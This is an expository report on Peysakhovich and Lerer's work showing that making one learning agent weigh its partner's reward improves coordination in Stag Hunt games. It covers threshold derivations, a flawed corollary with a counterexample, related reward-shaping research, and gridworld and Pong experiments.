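# Prosocial learning agents and the Markov Stag Hunt

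## The Stag Hunt and why selfish learners often settle for less

The Stag Hunt is a two-player game in which hunting together pays best, but a player who hunts alone does worse than one who stays home. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2018), in *Prosocial Learning Agents Solve Generalized Stag Hunts Better than Selfish Ones*, asked what the designer of one learning agent can do about this risk when the other agent is also learning and is outside the designer's control. They made the agent prosocial, meaning that it is rewarded when its partner is. They found that changing a single agent in this way can raise the chance that the pair ends up hunting together, and can increase that agent's own payoff.

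Alexander Peysakhovich and Adam Lerer, both at Facebook AI Research, contributed equally to the paper and listed their names in random order. They posted the full version on the preprint server arXiv in September 2017 and revised it that December. A two-page extended abstract followed in the proceedings of AAMAS 2018, a conference on autonomous agents held in Stockholm in July. The proofs and most of the experimental detail appear only in the full paper.

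### The game and its two equilibria

The game comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who must each stay at their post to catch a deer, though any of them would leave to chase a passing hare. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, treats the story as a prototype of the social contract and finds the same structure in Hume's example of two men rowing a boat, where one man's effort is wasted unless the other rows too. In Peysakhovich and Lerer's version, players forage for mushrooms instead of chasing hares. Each cell in the table below lists the agent's payoff first and its partner's second.

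| | Partner hunts | Partner forages |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent hunts** | h, h | g, c |
| **Agent forages** | c, g | m, m |

A generalized Stag Hunt is any game of this form with h > c ≥ m > g. Hunting together (h) gives the highest reward, followed by foraging, then hunting alone (g). Foraging may give a little more when the partner hunts (c) than when both forage (m), for instance because there is less competition for the mushrooms.

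A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by switching alone. Hunting together is an equilibrium, because a player who switches to foraging drops from h to c. Foraging together is also an equilibrium, because a player who switches to hunting drops from m to g. When one player hunts and the other forages, the pair is not an equilibrium, because either player could gain by switching alone.

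Each player earns more when both hunt, so game theorists call that equilibrium payoff-dominant. It would be the obvious choice if each player could be sure the other would hunt.

### How sure a player must be

Let p be the probability that the partner hunts. A selfish player, one who counts only its own payoff, expects

hunting: p·h + (1 − p)·g

foraging: p·c + (1 − p)·m

Hunting is at least as good when p(h − c) ≥ (1 − p)(m − g). Solving for p gives the lowest probability at which the player is willing to hunt:

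p* = (m − g) / (h + m − g − c)

The numerator, m − g, is what a player loses by hunting alone. The denominator is this loss plus h − c, which is what a player loses by foraging while the partner hunts. A lower payoff for hunting alone therefore raises the threshold, and a higher payoff for hunting together lowers it.

If h = 2, m = c = 1 and g = −2, then p* = 3/4. A player who thinks the partner will hunt with probability 0.7 expects 0.8 from hunting and 1 from foraging, and so forages, even though the partner will probably hunt. Skyrms uses payoffs of 4, 3 and 0, which is the same game with two points added to every payoff, so the threshold is still 3/4.

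Suppose each player now estimates p from a running count of its partner's past choices, and both start as if they had already watched ten rounds. If each starts with a count of eight hunts, both estimates are 0.80 and both players hunt. The estimates then rise to 9/11 (0.82), then 10/12 (0.83), and continue towards 1. If each starts with a count of seven, both estimates are 0.70 and both players forage. The estimates then fall to 7/11 (0.64), then 7/12 (0.58), and continue towards 0. The payoffs are the same in both cases, so the small difference in initial trust determines whether the players settle on hunting or foraging.

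If one player starts with an estimate of 0.80 and the other with 0.70, the first hunts and the second forages in the opening round. Each then adds the other's move to its count, and both estimates become 8/11, or about 0.73. This is below the threshold, so both forage from then on.

An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which learning ends at that equilibrium. In this example, a starting point is a pair of beliefs, one for each player. If the two beliefs are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, both exceed 0.75 one time in sixteen, and both fall below it nine times in sixteen. In the remaining six in sixteen, one belief is above 0.75 and the other is below, and the result depends on how far apart the beliefs are and how fast each player revises theirs.

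### When foraging is the safer bet

The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a second way to rank equilibria. An equilibrium is risk-dominant if its action is the better choice against a partner who is equally likely to choose either action. Foraging is risk-dominant when p* > 1/2, or equivalently when m − g > h − c.

The inequalities that define a generalized Stag Hunt do not guarantee that foraging is risk-dominant. With h = 2 and m = c = 1, foraging is risk-dominant only if g is below 0. If g is 0.5, the threshold falls to 1/3, and hunting is both the higher-payoff and the risk-dominant equilibrium. The extended abstract calls "both forage" the risk-dominant equilibrium, which is correct for the harsh games it addresses but not for the whole class. A footnote in the full paper also reverses the comparison. This error does not affect the main theorem, because its proof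 uses p* directly.

Risk dominance has predicted the behavior of evolving populations well. In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993) studied a model in which successful strategies spread while random mutations continue. They found that in large populations playing symmetric two-by-two games with two strict equilibria, the long-run outcome is the risk-dominant one. Skyrms concludes that in a Stag Hunt where hunting hare is risk-dominant, chance can move a population from hare to stag and back, but when the chance variation is small, the population spends almost all its time hunting hare.

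People are less predictable. In *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020) pooled eight earlier experiments with 970 subjects and added a new one. They measured the basin of attraction of stag as the highest probability of the partner choosing hare at which stag is still the best reply, or 1 − p* in the notation used here. Three of the eight earlier experiments included a game with a basin of 0.25 that matches the worked example above once the payoffs are rescaled.

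The share of subjects choosing stag rose with the size of the basin, and the relation grew stronger with experience. Risk dominance alone predicted choices much less well. Where stag was not risk-dominant, everyone chose stag by the eighth round in some sessions and nobody did in others. Stag was risk-dominant in only two of the 18 pooled treatments, so the older data provide little evidence about such games. Still, the finding is encouraging for anyone trying to shift behavior, because it suggests that changing p* matters even when it does not cross one half.

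### Learners that treat each other as scenery

The agents in the paper use reinforcement learning and keep no explicit beliefs about their partners. Each agent acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behavior to collect more. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions, which usually gives each action a probability. Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly, in small steps in the direction that increases expected reward.

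The same threshold governs such an agent. Say it hunts with probability x while its partner hunts with probability p. The slope of its expected reward with respect to x is

p(h − c) − (1 − p)(m − g) = (h + m − g − c)(p − p*)

The first bracket is always positive, so the agent drifts towards hunting when p is above p* and towards foraging when p is below it. In the worked example the slope is 4p − 3. Two untrained agents that each pick an action by coin flip face a slope of −1, so both start to hunt less. That lowers p for each of them, which makes the slope more negative. If both agents start at fifty-fifty, they end up foraging exactly when p* exceeds 1/2, which is also the condition for foraging to be risk dominant.

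*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) describes the same drift toward hare in a game that pays 4 for a joint stag hunt, 0 for hunting stag alone, and 3 or 2 for hare, depending on the partner's choice. Against a partner acting at random, stag averages 2 and hare averages 2.5. Each agent therefore learns early to favor hare, and its caution then reinforces the other's.

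Peysakhovich and Lerer call this way of learning reactive training. A reactive learner maximizes its own reward by standard methods and treats the other agents as part of its environment, an approach textbooks call independent learning. It takes little compute, and Albrecht and colleagues note that it often performs as well as more elaborate algorithms. But as Garrido-Merchán (2026) explains in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, treating other agents as part of the environment is correct when their policies are frozen but not when all the agents are changing at once, as they are during training. In the worked example, hunting is worth 1.6 on average beside a partner who hunts nine times in ten, and 0 beside one who hunts half the time. A reactive learner detects only that hunting no longer yields a reward on average. It cannot take into account that its own foraging helped make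 its partner hunt less.

The poor outcome is not inevitable, however. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) tests agents with adjustable risk aversion in a gridworld Stag Hunt. The less risk-averse agents reached the payoff-dominant outcome, with team returns near 60, while the most risk-averse settled near 20. Two comparison algorithms also converged on the payoff-dominant strategy. But the payoff matrix given for that game is mild. It awards 4 for a joint hunt, 2 for hare and 0 for hunting alone, which puts p* at one half.

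That experiment, like the gridworld games in Peysakhovich and Lerer's paper, uses a Markov game, which runs over many steps. At each step the world is in some state, such as the positions of the agents on a board, and the agents' joint actions determine both their rewards and the next state. The payoff table above is the special case with a single state. In a larger game, hunting is a policy for moving about the board rather than a single action, and an agent has to learn how to hunt while it is also learning whether hunting leads to higher rewards.

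### Coordination games and social dilemmas

The Stag Hunt is a coordination game in which the best outcome for both players is an equilibrium, and the difficulty is reaching it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, the best joint outcome is not an equilibrium, because each player gains by defecting whatever the other does. With the payoffs Skyrms uses for that game, a defector gets 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 2 instead of 1 against another defector. Trust does not help, since even a player who is certain the other will cooperate does better by defecting.

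Repetition can turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt. Skyrms supposes that after each round there is a 0.6 chance of another, and allows two strategies: always defect, or cooperate until the other player defects and then retaliate. Two retaliators expect 7.5 each and two defectors 5 each. When a defector meets a retaliator, the defector expects 7 and the retaliator 4. These payoffs satisfy the Stag Hunt condition h > c ≥ m > g. Defecting is no longer always the better choice, but the retaliating strategy is better only if the other player is more than 2/3 likely to use it too.

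Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) count the Stag Hunt as a social dilemma in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. Their definition requires that mutual cooperation pay more than mutual defection, more than cooperating alone, and more than the average of the lone cooperator's and lone defector's payoffs. It also requires a motive to defect, which can be greed (defecting against a cooperator pays more than cooperating) or fear (mutual defection pays more than cooperating alone). Every generalized Stag Hunt meets these conditions through fear only, while the Prisoner's Dilemma has both motives. This report instead uses "social dilemma" only for games where mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because the remedy that Peysakhovich and Lerer propose depends on that difference.

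Leibo and colleagues, then at DeepMind, had published their paper earlier in 2017, and it provided much of the background. They extended social dilemmas from payoff tables to Markov games and trained reactive learners in two of them. In Gathering, two agents collect apples and can use a beam to knock each other out of play for a while. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey and earn more if both are close by at the capture. To see what kind of dilemma each game contained, the researchers trained cooperative and defecting policies under different conditions, paired them and recorded the average payoffs in a two-by-two table. The dilemmas in Gathering were mostly Prisoner's Dilemmas. Wolfpack yielded Prisoner's Dilemmas, Stag Hunts and games of Chicken, in which greed is the only motive to defect.

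Agents with larger neural networks were more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. The researchers' explanation is that aiming a beam at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, whereas hunting as a pair is harder to learn than hunting alone. The equilibrium a pair of learners reaches can therefore depend on how hard each behavior is to discover, as well as on its payoff.

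Researchers still use sequential social dilemmas as a test bed, as in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2026). Leibo and colleagues described what happens when every agent follows a given learning rule, without changing the rule. Peysakhovich and Lerer studied the problem from the position of a designer who controls one agent's reward but not its partner.

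## How weighing a partner's reward changes which equilibrium is reached

A designer who has no control over the partner can still choose what their own agent learns to maximize. Peysakhovich and Lerer replace the agent's reward with a weighted average of its own reward and its partner's:

U = (1 − α) · own reward + α · partner's reward

An agent's prosociality, α, is the weight it gives its partner's reward. An agent with α = 0 is selfish. One with α = 0.5 counts both rewards equally, which the paper calls fully prosocial, and one with α = 1 is selfless and ignores its own reward. The game's rules and payoffs don't change, and the designer still judges the agent by its own reward. The method requires that the agent can observe its partner's reward.

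### The lower threshold

When both players hunt or both forage, they earn the same amount as each other, so the weighting leaves joint hunting worth h to the agent and joint foraging worth m. It changes the value of the other two outcomes. If the agent hunts while its partner forages, the agent earns g and the partner earns c, so the outcome is worth g + α(c − g) to the agent. If the roles are reversed, the outcome is worth c − α(c − g).

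If the partner hunts with probability p, the agent expects

hunting: p·h + (1 − p)·[g + α(c − g)]

foraging: p·[c − α(c − g)] + (1 − p)·m

Hunting is at least as good when

p·[h − c + α(c − g)] ≥ (1 − p)·[m − g − α(c − g)]

Moving the p terms to the left cancels α there and leaves

p·(h + m − g − c) ≥ (m − g) − α(c − g)

so the threshold is

p* = [(m − g) − α(c − g)] / (h + m − g − c)

When α = 0, this is the selfish threshold from the previous section. Because c is larger than g, the threshold falls linearly as α rises. The denominator does not depend on α because prosociality adds the same amount, α(c − g), to the advantage of hunting whether the partner hunts or forages. In a two-action Stag Hunt, making an agent prosocial therefore has the same effect on its choices as adding a fixed bonus to its reward for hunting.

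In the worked example (h = 2, m = c = 1, g = −2), the bonus is 3α, or 1.5 at α = 0.5, which lowers the threshold from 0.75 to 0.375. If the partner hunts, the agent raises its own payoff from 1 to 2 and its partner's from −2 to 2 by hunting too, so the advantage of hunting grows from 1 to 2.5. If the partner forages, an agent that hunts loses 3 points and its partner's payoff stays at 1. The agent's own loss has half the weight it had before, so it counts as 1.5.

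### Theorem 1

The paper's main theorem has two parts. First, in any generalized Stag Hunt, the basin of attraction of joint hunting grows with either player's prosociality, α. Second, there is a threshold ᾱ (0 < ᾱ ≤ 1) such that if either player's α reaches it, joint hunting is the only interior attractor. Learning then leads to joint hunting from any start at which each player assigns some chance to the other hunting.

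The proof first shows that prosociality does not create new equilibria. Joint hunting remains an equilibrium because h is the highest payoff in the game for both players, so no weighting can make another outcome better. One player hunting while the other forages is never an equilibrium, since the forager always does better by joining the hunt. Joint foraging is therefore the only equilibrium that prosociality can remove. The first part of the theorem then follows from the formula for p*, which shows that p* falls as α rises.

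For the second part, setting p* to zero gives

ᾱ = (m − g) / (c − g)

When the weight on the partner's reward is ᾱ, hunting is weakly dominant, meaning it is never worse than foraging and is better whenever the partner might hunt. The Stag Hunt inequalities imply that 0 < m − g ≤ c − g, so ᾱ lies between 0 and 1.

If c is larger than m, ᾱ is below 1, and an agent whose weight on its partner's reward exceeds ᾱ prefers to hunt even when it is certain that its partner will forage. If c equals m, as in the worked example, ᾱ is exactly 1. Even a selfless agent is indifferent when its partner is certain to forage, because the partner earns the same whether the agent hunts or forages. An earlier version of Peysakhovich and Lerer's paper placed ᾱ strictly below 1, which is wrong for games with c = m, including that version's example game. The later version corrects the range.

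### How the change reaches the partner

Only the prosocial agent's threshold falls. Its selfish partner still needs to be 75% sure that the prosocial agent will hunt before it hunts too, but it can become that sure by watching the prosocial agent keep hunting.

In the running-count example from the previous section, two selfish players who began at 0.80 and 0.70 both ended up foraging. Suppose the player who starts at 0.80 has α = 0.5. It hunts in the first round, and its estimate falls to 8/11. This is still far above its new threshold of 0.375, so it hunts again. After two rounds the partner has counted nine hunts in twelve, so its estimate is 0.75 and it is now willing to hunt. The pair hunts from then on. The prosocial agent earns 3 points less in the second round than a selfish one would have, then 1 point more in every later round, so it recovers the loss by the end of the fifth round.

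Persistence can also fail. If the agent's estimate starts at 0.70 and its partner's at 0.50, the agent hunts alone for nine rounds. Its estimate then falls to 7/19, or 0.37, and it switches to foraging. The partner's estimate has risen to 14/19, or 0.74, and one more round would have made it hunt. Instead, both players now forage for good, and the agent has lost 27 points compared with foraging from the start. Peysakhovich and Lerer conclude from Theorem 1 that an agent can raise its expected payoff after convergence by becoming more prosocial. That conclusion does not cover losses before convergence, such as these 27 points.

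The table below shows how the basins change when starting beliefs are again spread evenly between 0 and 1. The last column shows how the undecided cases turn out under one learning rule, the running count, assuming each player has a long enough history that a single round barely changes its estimate.

| Agents with α = 0.5 | Certain to hunt | Certain to forage | Depends on learning rule | Hunting in total, with running counts |
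|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6.25% | 56.25% | 37.5% | 8.3% |
| One | 15.6% | 28.1% | 56.25% | 31.25% |
| Both | 39.1% | 14.1% | 46.9% | 77.5% |

Making one agent prosocial halves the share of starting points that are certain to end in foraging. Most of the points that leave this group become undecided, and the share certain to end in hunting rises by only about nine percentage points. The designer's gain therefore depends heavily on how the two players learn. When they learn from running counts, one prosocial agent nearly quadruples the total share that ends in hunting, though foraging remains more common. Under this rule, the change never turns a hunting outcome into a foraging one, because a lower threshold can only make the agent hunt in more rounds, and each added round raises the partner's estimate of how often the agent hunts.

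### What a weight of one half cannot guarantee

In the worked example ᾱ is 1, so an agent with α = 0.5 enlarges the basin of joint hunting but cannot guarantee that outcome or even make it risk-dominant. When the players have different thresholds, one may prefer to hunt with a partner who is equally likely to hunt or forage, while the other prefers to forage. Harsanyi and Selten's general test therefore multiplies the losses each player would take by being the only one to switch away from an equilibrium, and compares the products. The selfish player loses 1 by switching from joint hunting and the prosocial player loses 2.5, for a product of 2.5. They lose 3 and 1.5 by switching from joint foraging, for a product of 4.5. Foraging is still risk-dominant because its product is larger.

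Equivalently, hunting is risk-dominant if the two agents' thresholds add up to less than 1. Here they add up to 1.125, so it is not. With h = 2 and m = c = 1, a single agent at α = 0.5 makes hunting risk-dominant for the pair only if g is above −1. At g = −2, that agent would need an α above 2/3. If both agents have α = 0.5, however, hunting is risk-dominant in every generalized Stag Hunt, because h exceeds m and each threshold is therefore below one half.

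The same condition applies to two simple policy gradient learners that each start by hunting with probability 0.5 and adjust at equal speed. In the worked example, the prosocial agent's slope is 4p − 1.5, where p is its partner's probability of hunting. This slope is +0.5 at the start, while the selfish partner's is −1, so the partner's probability of hunting initially falls twice as fast as the agent's rises. Once p drops below 0.375, the agent also begins to hunt less often, and both end up foraging.

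A higher α would avoid this, but Peysakhovich and Lerer recommend staying at or below 0.5, and their experiments compare only 0 and 0.5. They are concerned that in games that are not Stag Hunts throughout, an agent with α near 1 may learn behavior that is bad for itself and also lowers the total payoff. With α = 0.8, an agent would give up 3 points to bring its partner 1. With α at or below 0.5, it accepts a lower payoff only if its partner gains more than it loses, so the total rises. The lower α is, the larger the partner's gain must be. In social dilemmas, however, a partner can still take the gains and give nothing back.

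The recommended limit rules out the theorem's guarantee in most harsh games. For ᾱ to be 0.5 or less, c + g must be at least 2m, so a lone hunter and a forager together must earn at least as much as two foragers. A game with h = 4, c = 3, m = 1 and g = 0 meets this condition, with ᾱ = 1/3. The condition fails when the stag gores a lone hunter and a forager gains little from foraging alone. In those games, a designer who keeps to the limit can make joint hunting more likely but not certain.

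### Earlier ways of changing an agent's reward

Peysakhovich and Lerer present their method as an extension of reward shaping, in which a designer adds artificial rewards to guide learning. In the potential-based form, the designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the agent's reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the agent's discount factor for future rewards. Over a whole run, these added rewards cancel except for a term that depends only on the starting state. Since that term is the same for every policy, the added rewards cannot change how policies rank.

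*Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) proves that potential-based shaping rewards leave a game's Nash equilibria unchanged, however many agents receive them. It also proves that for Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a running estimate of each action's long-term value, adding these rewards is equivalent to choosing different initial estimates. Shaping can therefore change which equilibrium the agents reach, because it changes what they try early on.

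Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a small game in which one agent first chooses between a safe payoff of 9 and a gamble. In the gamble, the two agents earn 10 if their next actions match and lose 10 if they do not. Without shaping, the agents learned to gamble and match in 72% of cases. With well-chosen potentials they did so every time, and with misleading ones they always settled for the safe payoff. Devlin and Kudenko also tried extra rewards that were not potential-based, and these led the agents to mismatch, which is not an equilibrium of the game.

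Prosocial rewards are not potential-based. The bonus α(c − g) does not cancel over time, so it permanently changes the agent's goal, whereas potential-based shaping gives the agent a different starting point for learning. The bonus can also change the equilibria. In a Stag Hunt this is harmless because the only equilibrium it can remove is joint foraging, but that depends on the structure of the game. Potential-based shaping is safer in this respect, but it requires the designer to know which states are good, while a prosocial agent needs only its partner's reward.

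In *Social Reward Shaping in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman (2008) shaped the reward of one learner and paired that learner with an ordinary one. Peysakhovich and Lerer later described reward shaping as changing the learning rule of all agents, and counted the move to a single agent as their first contribution. The 2008 paper used a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. Its shaping potentials came from a strategy that cooperates whenever both players made the same choice in the previous round. At the 25th percentile of 1,000 runs, the shaped learner averaged 2.25 points a round and an unshaped one 1.51. The medians were almost identical, at 2.79 and 2.78, so shaping mainly prevented bad runs. Against a partner that always cooperated, the shaped learner went back to defecting. Peysakhovich and Lerer added the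 analysis of a single agent in Stag Hunts, with a reward that requires no prior knowledge of good states.

Peysakhovich and Lerer credit the idea of giving agents a joint reward to Yoshida, Dolan and Friston's *Game Theory of Mind* (2008), which models players who reason about each other's goals to different depths. In its simulated Stag Hunt, players who reason shallowly go after the rabbit, while those who reason more deeply cooperate to catch the stag. Yoshida and colleagues then show that players who do not reason about each other at all can reach the same equilibrium behavior if their utilities are changed to make states that are good for the other player attractive.

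The connection is looser than the citation implies. Yoshida and colleagues derive the altered utilities from the values that deep reasoners would assign to each state, not from a fixed weighted sum of two rewards. They also discuss behavior at equilibrium and make no claim about basins of attraction. They add that in some competitive games, understanding what the other player wants leads to very different behavior from valuing it.

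### Games with more than two strategies

Corollary 1 extends the theorem to symmetric two-player games with N strategies. It requires that the only pure equilibria be those in which both players choose the same strategy, and that the game restricted to any two strategies be a generalized Stag Hunt. The corollary asserts that, under these conditions, the players can converge only to the payoff-dominant equilibrium if either player's α exceeds some level ᾱ.

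In the proof, Peysakhovich and Lerer rank the strategies from best to worst by the payoff when both players use the same one. They then take a strategy i and a lower-ranked strategy j and argue, as in Theorem 1, that a sufficiently prosocial agent prefers i to j whether its partner plays i or j. They conclude that i weakly dominates j. But dominance requires i to be at least as good as j against every strategy the partner might play, and they do not check strategies other than i and j.

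A game with three strategies shows that the gap exists. In the table below, the rows are a player's strategies, the columns are its partner's, and each cell gives the player's payoff.

| | Partner plays 1 | Partner plays 2 | Partner plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plays 1** | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Plays 2** | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| **Plays 3** | 3 | 5 | 2 |

Every pair of strategies in this game forms a generalized Stag Hunt, and the only pure equilibria are the three in which both players choose the same strategy. When a selfless agent's partner plays strategy 3, the partner earns 3 if the agent plays strategy 1 and 5 if the agent plays strategy 2. The agent therefore prefers strategy 2 to strategy 1 in this case, so strategy 1 does not dominate strategy 2.

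The corollary's conclusion still holds for players who always choose the best reply to their partner's last move. Suppose α is above 0.75 and both players start at strategy 3. The prosocial agent switches to 2, and its selfish partner's best reply to 2 is also 2. The prosocial agent then switches to 1, and the partner follows again.

This repair works in general if c is larger than m for every pair of strategies and α exceeds the highest pairwise ᾱ. If the partner plays anything but the best strategy, the agent then prefers some higher-ranked strategy to matching the partner, and prefers matching to any lower-ranked strategy. A selfish partner's best reply is always to match the agent, so the pair moves only to higher-ranked strategies until both play the best one.

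If c equals m in any pair, that pair's ᾱ is 1. The corollary requires α to exceed ᾱ, but no agent can have an α above 1, so the corollary cannot apply. The repaired argument also does not cover learners that respond to a mixture of their partner's strategies, as policy gradient agents do.

An agent that stays within the recommended limit on α may get only partway to the highest-paying equilibrium. In the three-strategy game, moving from strategy 3 to strategy 2 requires α above 0.4, and moving from strategy 2 to strategy 1 requires α above 0.75. With α = 0.5, two best-reply players who start at strategy 3 move to strategy 2 and stay there. Each then earns 6 per round, compared with 2 at strategy 3 and 10 at strategy 1.

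## The experiments, from matrix games to gridworlds and Pong

Theorem 1 shows that prosociality enlarges the basin of joint hunting, but the size of the gain depends on the payoffs and on how the agents learn. Peysakhovich and Lerer measured the gain in simulations, from the two-action game to a version of Pong that agents learned from screen pixels. Making one agent prosocial clearly helped in the two-action game but had little effect in some five-player games and, more surprisingly, in the Markov Stag Hunt.

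### The two-action game

The first experiment fixed h = 2 and m = c = 1 and varied g. Each agent had a softmax policy, which turns a score for each action into a probability. The agents started with random scores and adjusted them by policy gradient. Each pair played 400 rounds, and the researchers averaged its behavior over the last 50. They repeated this 300 times and averaged the results.

Selfish pairs hunted less as the payoff for hunting alone fell. Making one agent fully prosocial (α = 0.5) increased joint hunting almost as much as making both agents prosocial. One prosocial agent also improved coordination in an earlier version of the test, which Peysakhovich and Lerer ran with 2,000 rounds, 100 pairs and a 5% chance of a random action in each round.

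One prosocial agent probably does not do almost as well as two at every g. For the simple policy gradient learners described earlier, one is enough only when g is above −1, while two are enough at any g. Random starting policies make that boundary less sharp, but a second prosocial agent should still make a difference in harsher games.

### Groups of five

The next test placed five agents on a network. In each round, every agent chose to hunt or forage and played that one action against all its neighbors. In the star network, four outer agents each had the central agent as their only neighbor. In the fully connected network, all five agents were neighbors.

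Making only the central agent of the star prosocial greatly raised the chance that the whole group would end up hunting. In the fully connected network, a single agent had little influence over the outcome. This is because, with g = −2, a selfish agent hunts if it expects at least 75% of its neighbors to hunt. An outer agent on the star has only the center as a neighbor, so it hunts once it is at least 75% sure that the center will hunt. An agent in the fully connected network has four neighbors. Even if one is certain to hunt, the other three must each hunt with a probability of at least 67%, which is only slightly below the 75% needed otherwise.

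The weak-link game has more choices as well as more players. Each of five players picks an effort level from 0 to 5 and receives

A × (lowest effort in the group) − own effort

If A is above 1, any effort level that all five players share is an equilibrium, and everyone earns the most when that level is 5. Peysakhovich and Lerer varied A and the players' prosociality, with 100 runs. A prosocial player's reward combined its own payoff with the group's average payoff, because the group's total would have outweighed the player's own payoff. Even with five prosocial players and a high A, the groups coordinated poorly on the best equilibrium.

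Prosociality raises effort only slightly here. An extra unit of effort raises the group's lowest effort only if all four other players work at least that hard. Suppose A = 2 and the others choose at random. Going from 0 to 1 raises the minimum with probability (5/6)⁴, or 0.48, for an expected return of 0.96. Going from 1 to 2 does so with probability (4/6)⁴, or 0.20, for an expected return of 0.40. Each unit of effort subtracts 1 from a selfish player's payoff, more than either return, so it chooses 0. At α = 0.5 the loss falls to 0.6, with 0.5 from the player's own payoff and 0.1 from the group average. The prosocial player therefore chooses 1, still far below the maximum of 5.

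People fail at this game too. *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports the classic experiment. Subjects chose efforts from 1 to 7, and each received 60 cents, plus 20 cents for each unit of the group's lowest effort, minus 10 cents for each unit of their own. This is the same trade-off as A = 2. In groups of 14 to 16, 72% of subjects had reached an effort of 1 within ten rounds, according to Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*.

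Group size strongly affects coordination. In the same experiment, 12 of 14 fixed pairs reached the highest effort. Weber's *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (2006) compiled results from several such studies. By the fifth round, 18% of three-person groups were coordinating on the highest effort, and none of the six-person groups were. The agents' failure in groups of five is therefore not unique to policy gradient learning.

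Another of van Huyck and colleagues' treatments suggests that removing the cost of effort would fix the problem. Without the cost, 84% of subjects chose the highest effort immediately, and 96% had done so by the fifth round. When the cost was restored, 84% fell to the lowest effort within five rounds. A weight of one half on the group's average payoff reduces the penalty for effort but doesn't remove it.

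### Rules of the four Markov games

In each of the three gridworlds, two agents move up, down, left or right on a 5×5 board. In the Markov Stag Hunt, the board also holds two plants and a stag. An agent that moves onto a plant gains 1 point, and the plant reappears elsewhere. An agent that moves onto the stag alone loses points, and the researchers varied the size of this gore penalty. If both agents move onto the stag at the same time, each gains 5 points and the stag reappears at random. At each step the stag moves towards the nearer agent, but it can never catch an agent that keeps moving away.

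The table shows how each event counts towards an agent's reward.

| Event | Selfish (α = 0) | Fully prosocial (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Both catch the stag | 5 | 5 |
| Agent picks up a plant | 1 | 0.5 |
| Partner picks up a plant | 0 | 0.5 |
| Stag gores the agent | −(full penalty) | −(half the penalty) |
| Stag gores the partner | 0 | −(half the penalty) |

For a prosocial agent, a joint catch is worth ten plants that it gathers itself, instead of five, and being gored hurts half as much. The agent also loses points when the stag gores its partner, which gives it a reason to join its partner at the stag.

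In Harvest, plants appear at random, with at most four on the board. Each plant starts young, matures after a random delay and later dies, with an expected life of 20 steps. An agent that picks a young plant gets 1 point, while picking a mature plant gives both agents 2 points. Both agents therefore do better if they wait, but an agent that waits may lose the plant to its partner. This risk increases when plants stay young for longer.

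In Escalation, a marker lights up one square. If both agents step onto it together, each gains 1 point and an adjacent square lights up. The agents can continue this streak until one of them leaves the path. The game then ends, and the other agent loses points equal to the streak's length times a fixed multiplier. Both agents can observe the streak's length. Stopping at any given length can be an equilibrium, and the risk of continuing grows with every step.

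For example, with a multiplier of 0.5 and a streak of 10, an agent loses 5 points if its partner exits and gains 1 from one more joint step. Considering only that step, a selfish agent should continue if it is at least 83% sure that its partner will too, and a fully prosocial agent should continue if it is at least 42% sure.

Escalation Pong applies the same idea to the Atari game. Every time a player hits the ball, both players gain 1 point. If one player misses, the game ends and the *other* player receives a penalty proportional to the number of hits so far, whereas in ordinary Pong a player gains when its opponent misses. The game can also end at random.

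### Training and results

The agents chose their moves using convolutional neural networks, which process images. In the gridworlds, Peysakhovich and Lerer trained them with REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method. Training lasted 200,000 episodes for the Markov Stag Hunt and Harvest and 500,000 for Escalation, whose episodes ran for at most 50 steps. In the Markov Stag Hunt, they also gave agents a small reward for varying their actions, which encourages exploration.

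The Pong agents learned with A3C, a method that runs many copies of a game in parallel and learns to estimate future rewards. They played 380,000 games, which took three to four hours on a 40-core machine. A patch in the middle of the screen grew brighter as the number of hits rose, so that the agents could see how much was at stake.

Each experiment compared a pair of selfish agents, a pair of prosocial agents, and a mixed pair. The researchers judged the result by the controlled agent's own payoff alone. Both agents always began untrained, so the experiments do not show how a prosocial agent would do with a partner that had already learned to forage.

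Across the four games, higher risk led to less coordination and prosociality led to more. In the two Escalation games, payoffs changed smoothly with risk and prosociality because agents can learn to cooperate for slightly longer or shorter streaks. Pairs tended to learn to always or never wait in Harvest, and to always or never hunt the stag in the Markov Stag Hunt. Prosociality had the least effect in the Markov Stag Hunt and in Harvest at very high risk.

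One prosocial agent helped in Harvest but made little difference in the Markov Stag Hunt. This qualifies Peysakhovich and Lerer's claim, in the first version of their paper, that even one prosocial agent could improve outcomes in each of the three gridworlds. They again described the benefit of a single prosocial agent in their 2018 extended abstract, without mentioning the exception.

It is hard to tell how large the gains were because the researchers plotted the results as curves with error bars, gave no table of final payoffs, and did not state how many training runs each gridworld curve was based on. They tested only α = 0 and α = 0.5, so the results do not show whether a smaller weight would have been enough, or whether a larger one would have worked in the Markov Stag Hunt. The boards are also tiny, and on a larger board two untrained agents would meet at the stag by chance even less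 often.

### Why the chased agent learns to avoid the stag

Peysakhovich and Lerer attribute the difference between the two games to what agents encounter while they are still moving at random. The stag chases the nearer agent, so that agent is likely to meet it alone, lose points and learn to stay away. The two agents can catch the stag together only if the partner wanders onto it at the same moment.

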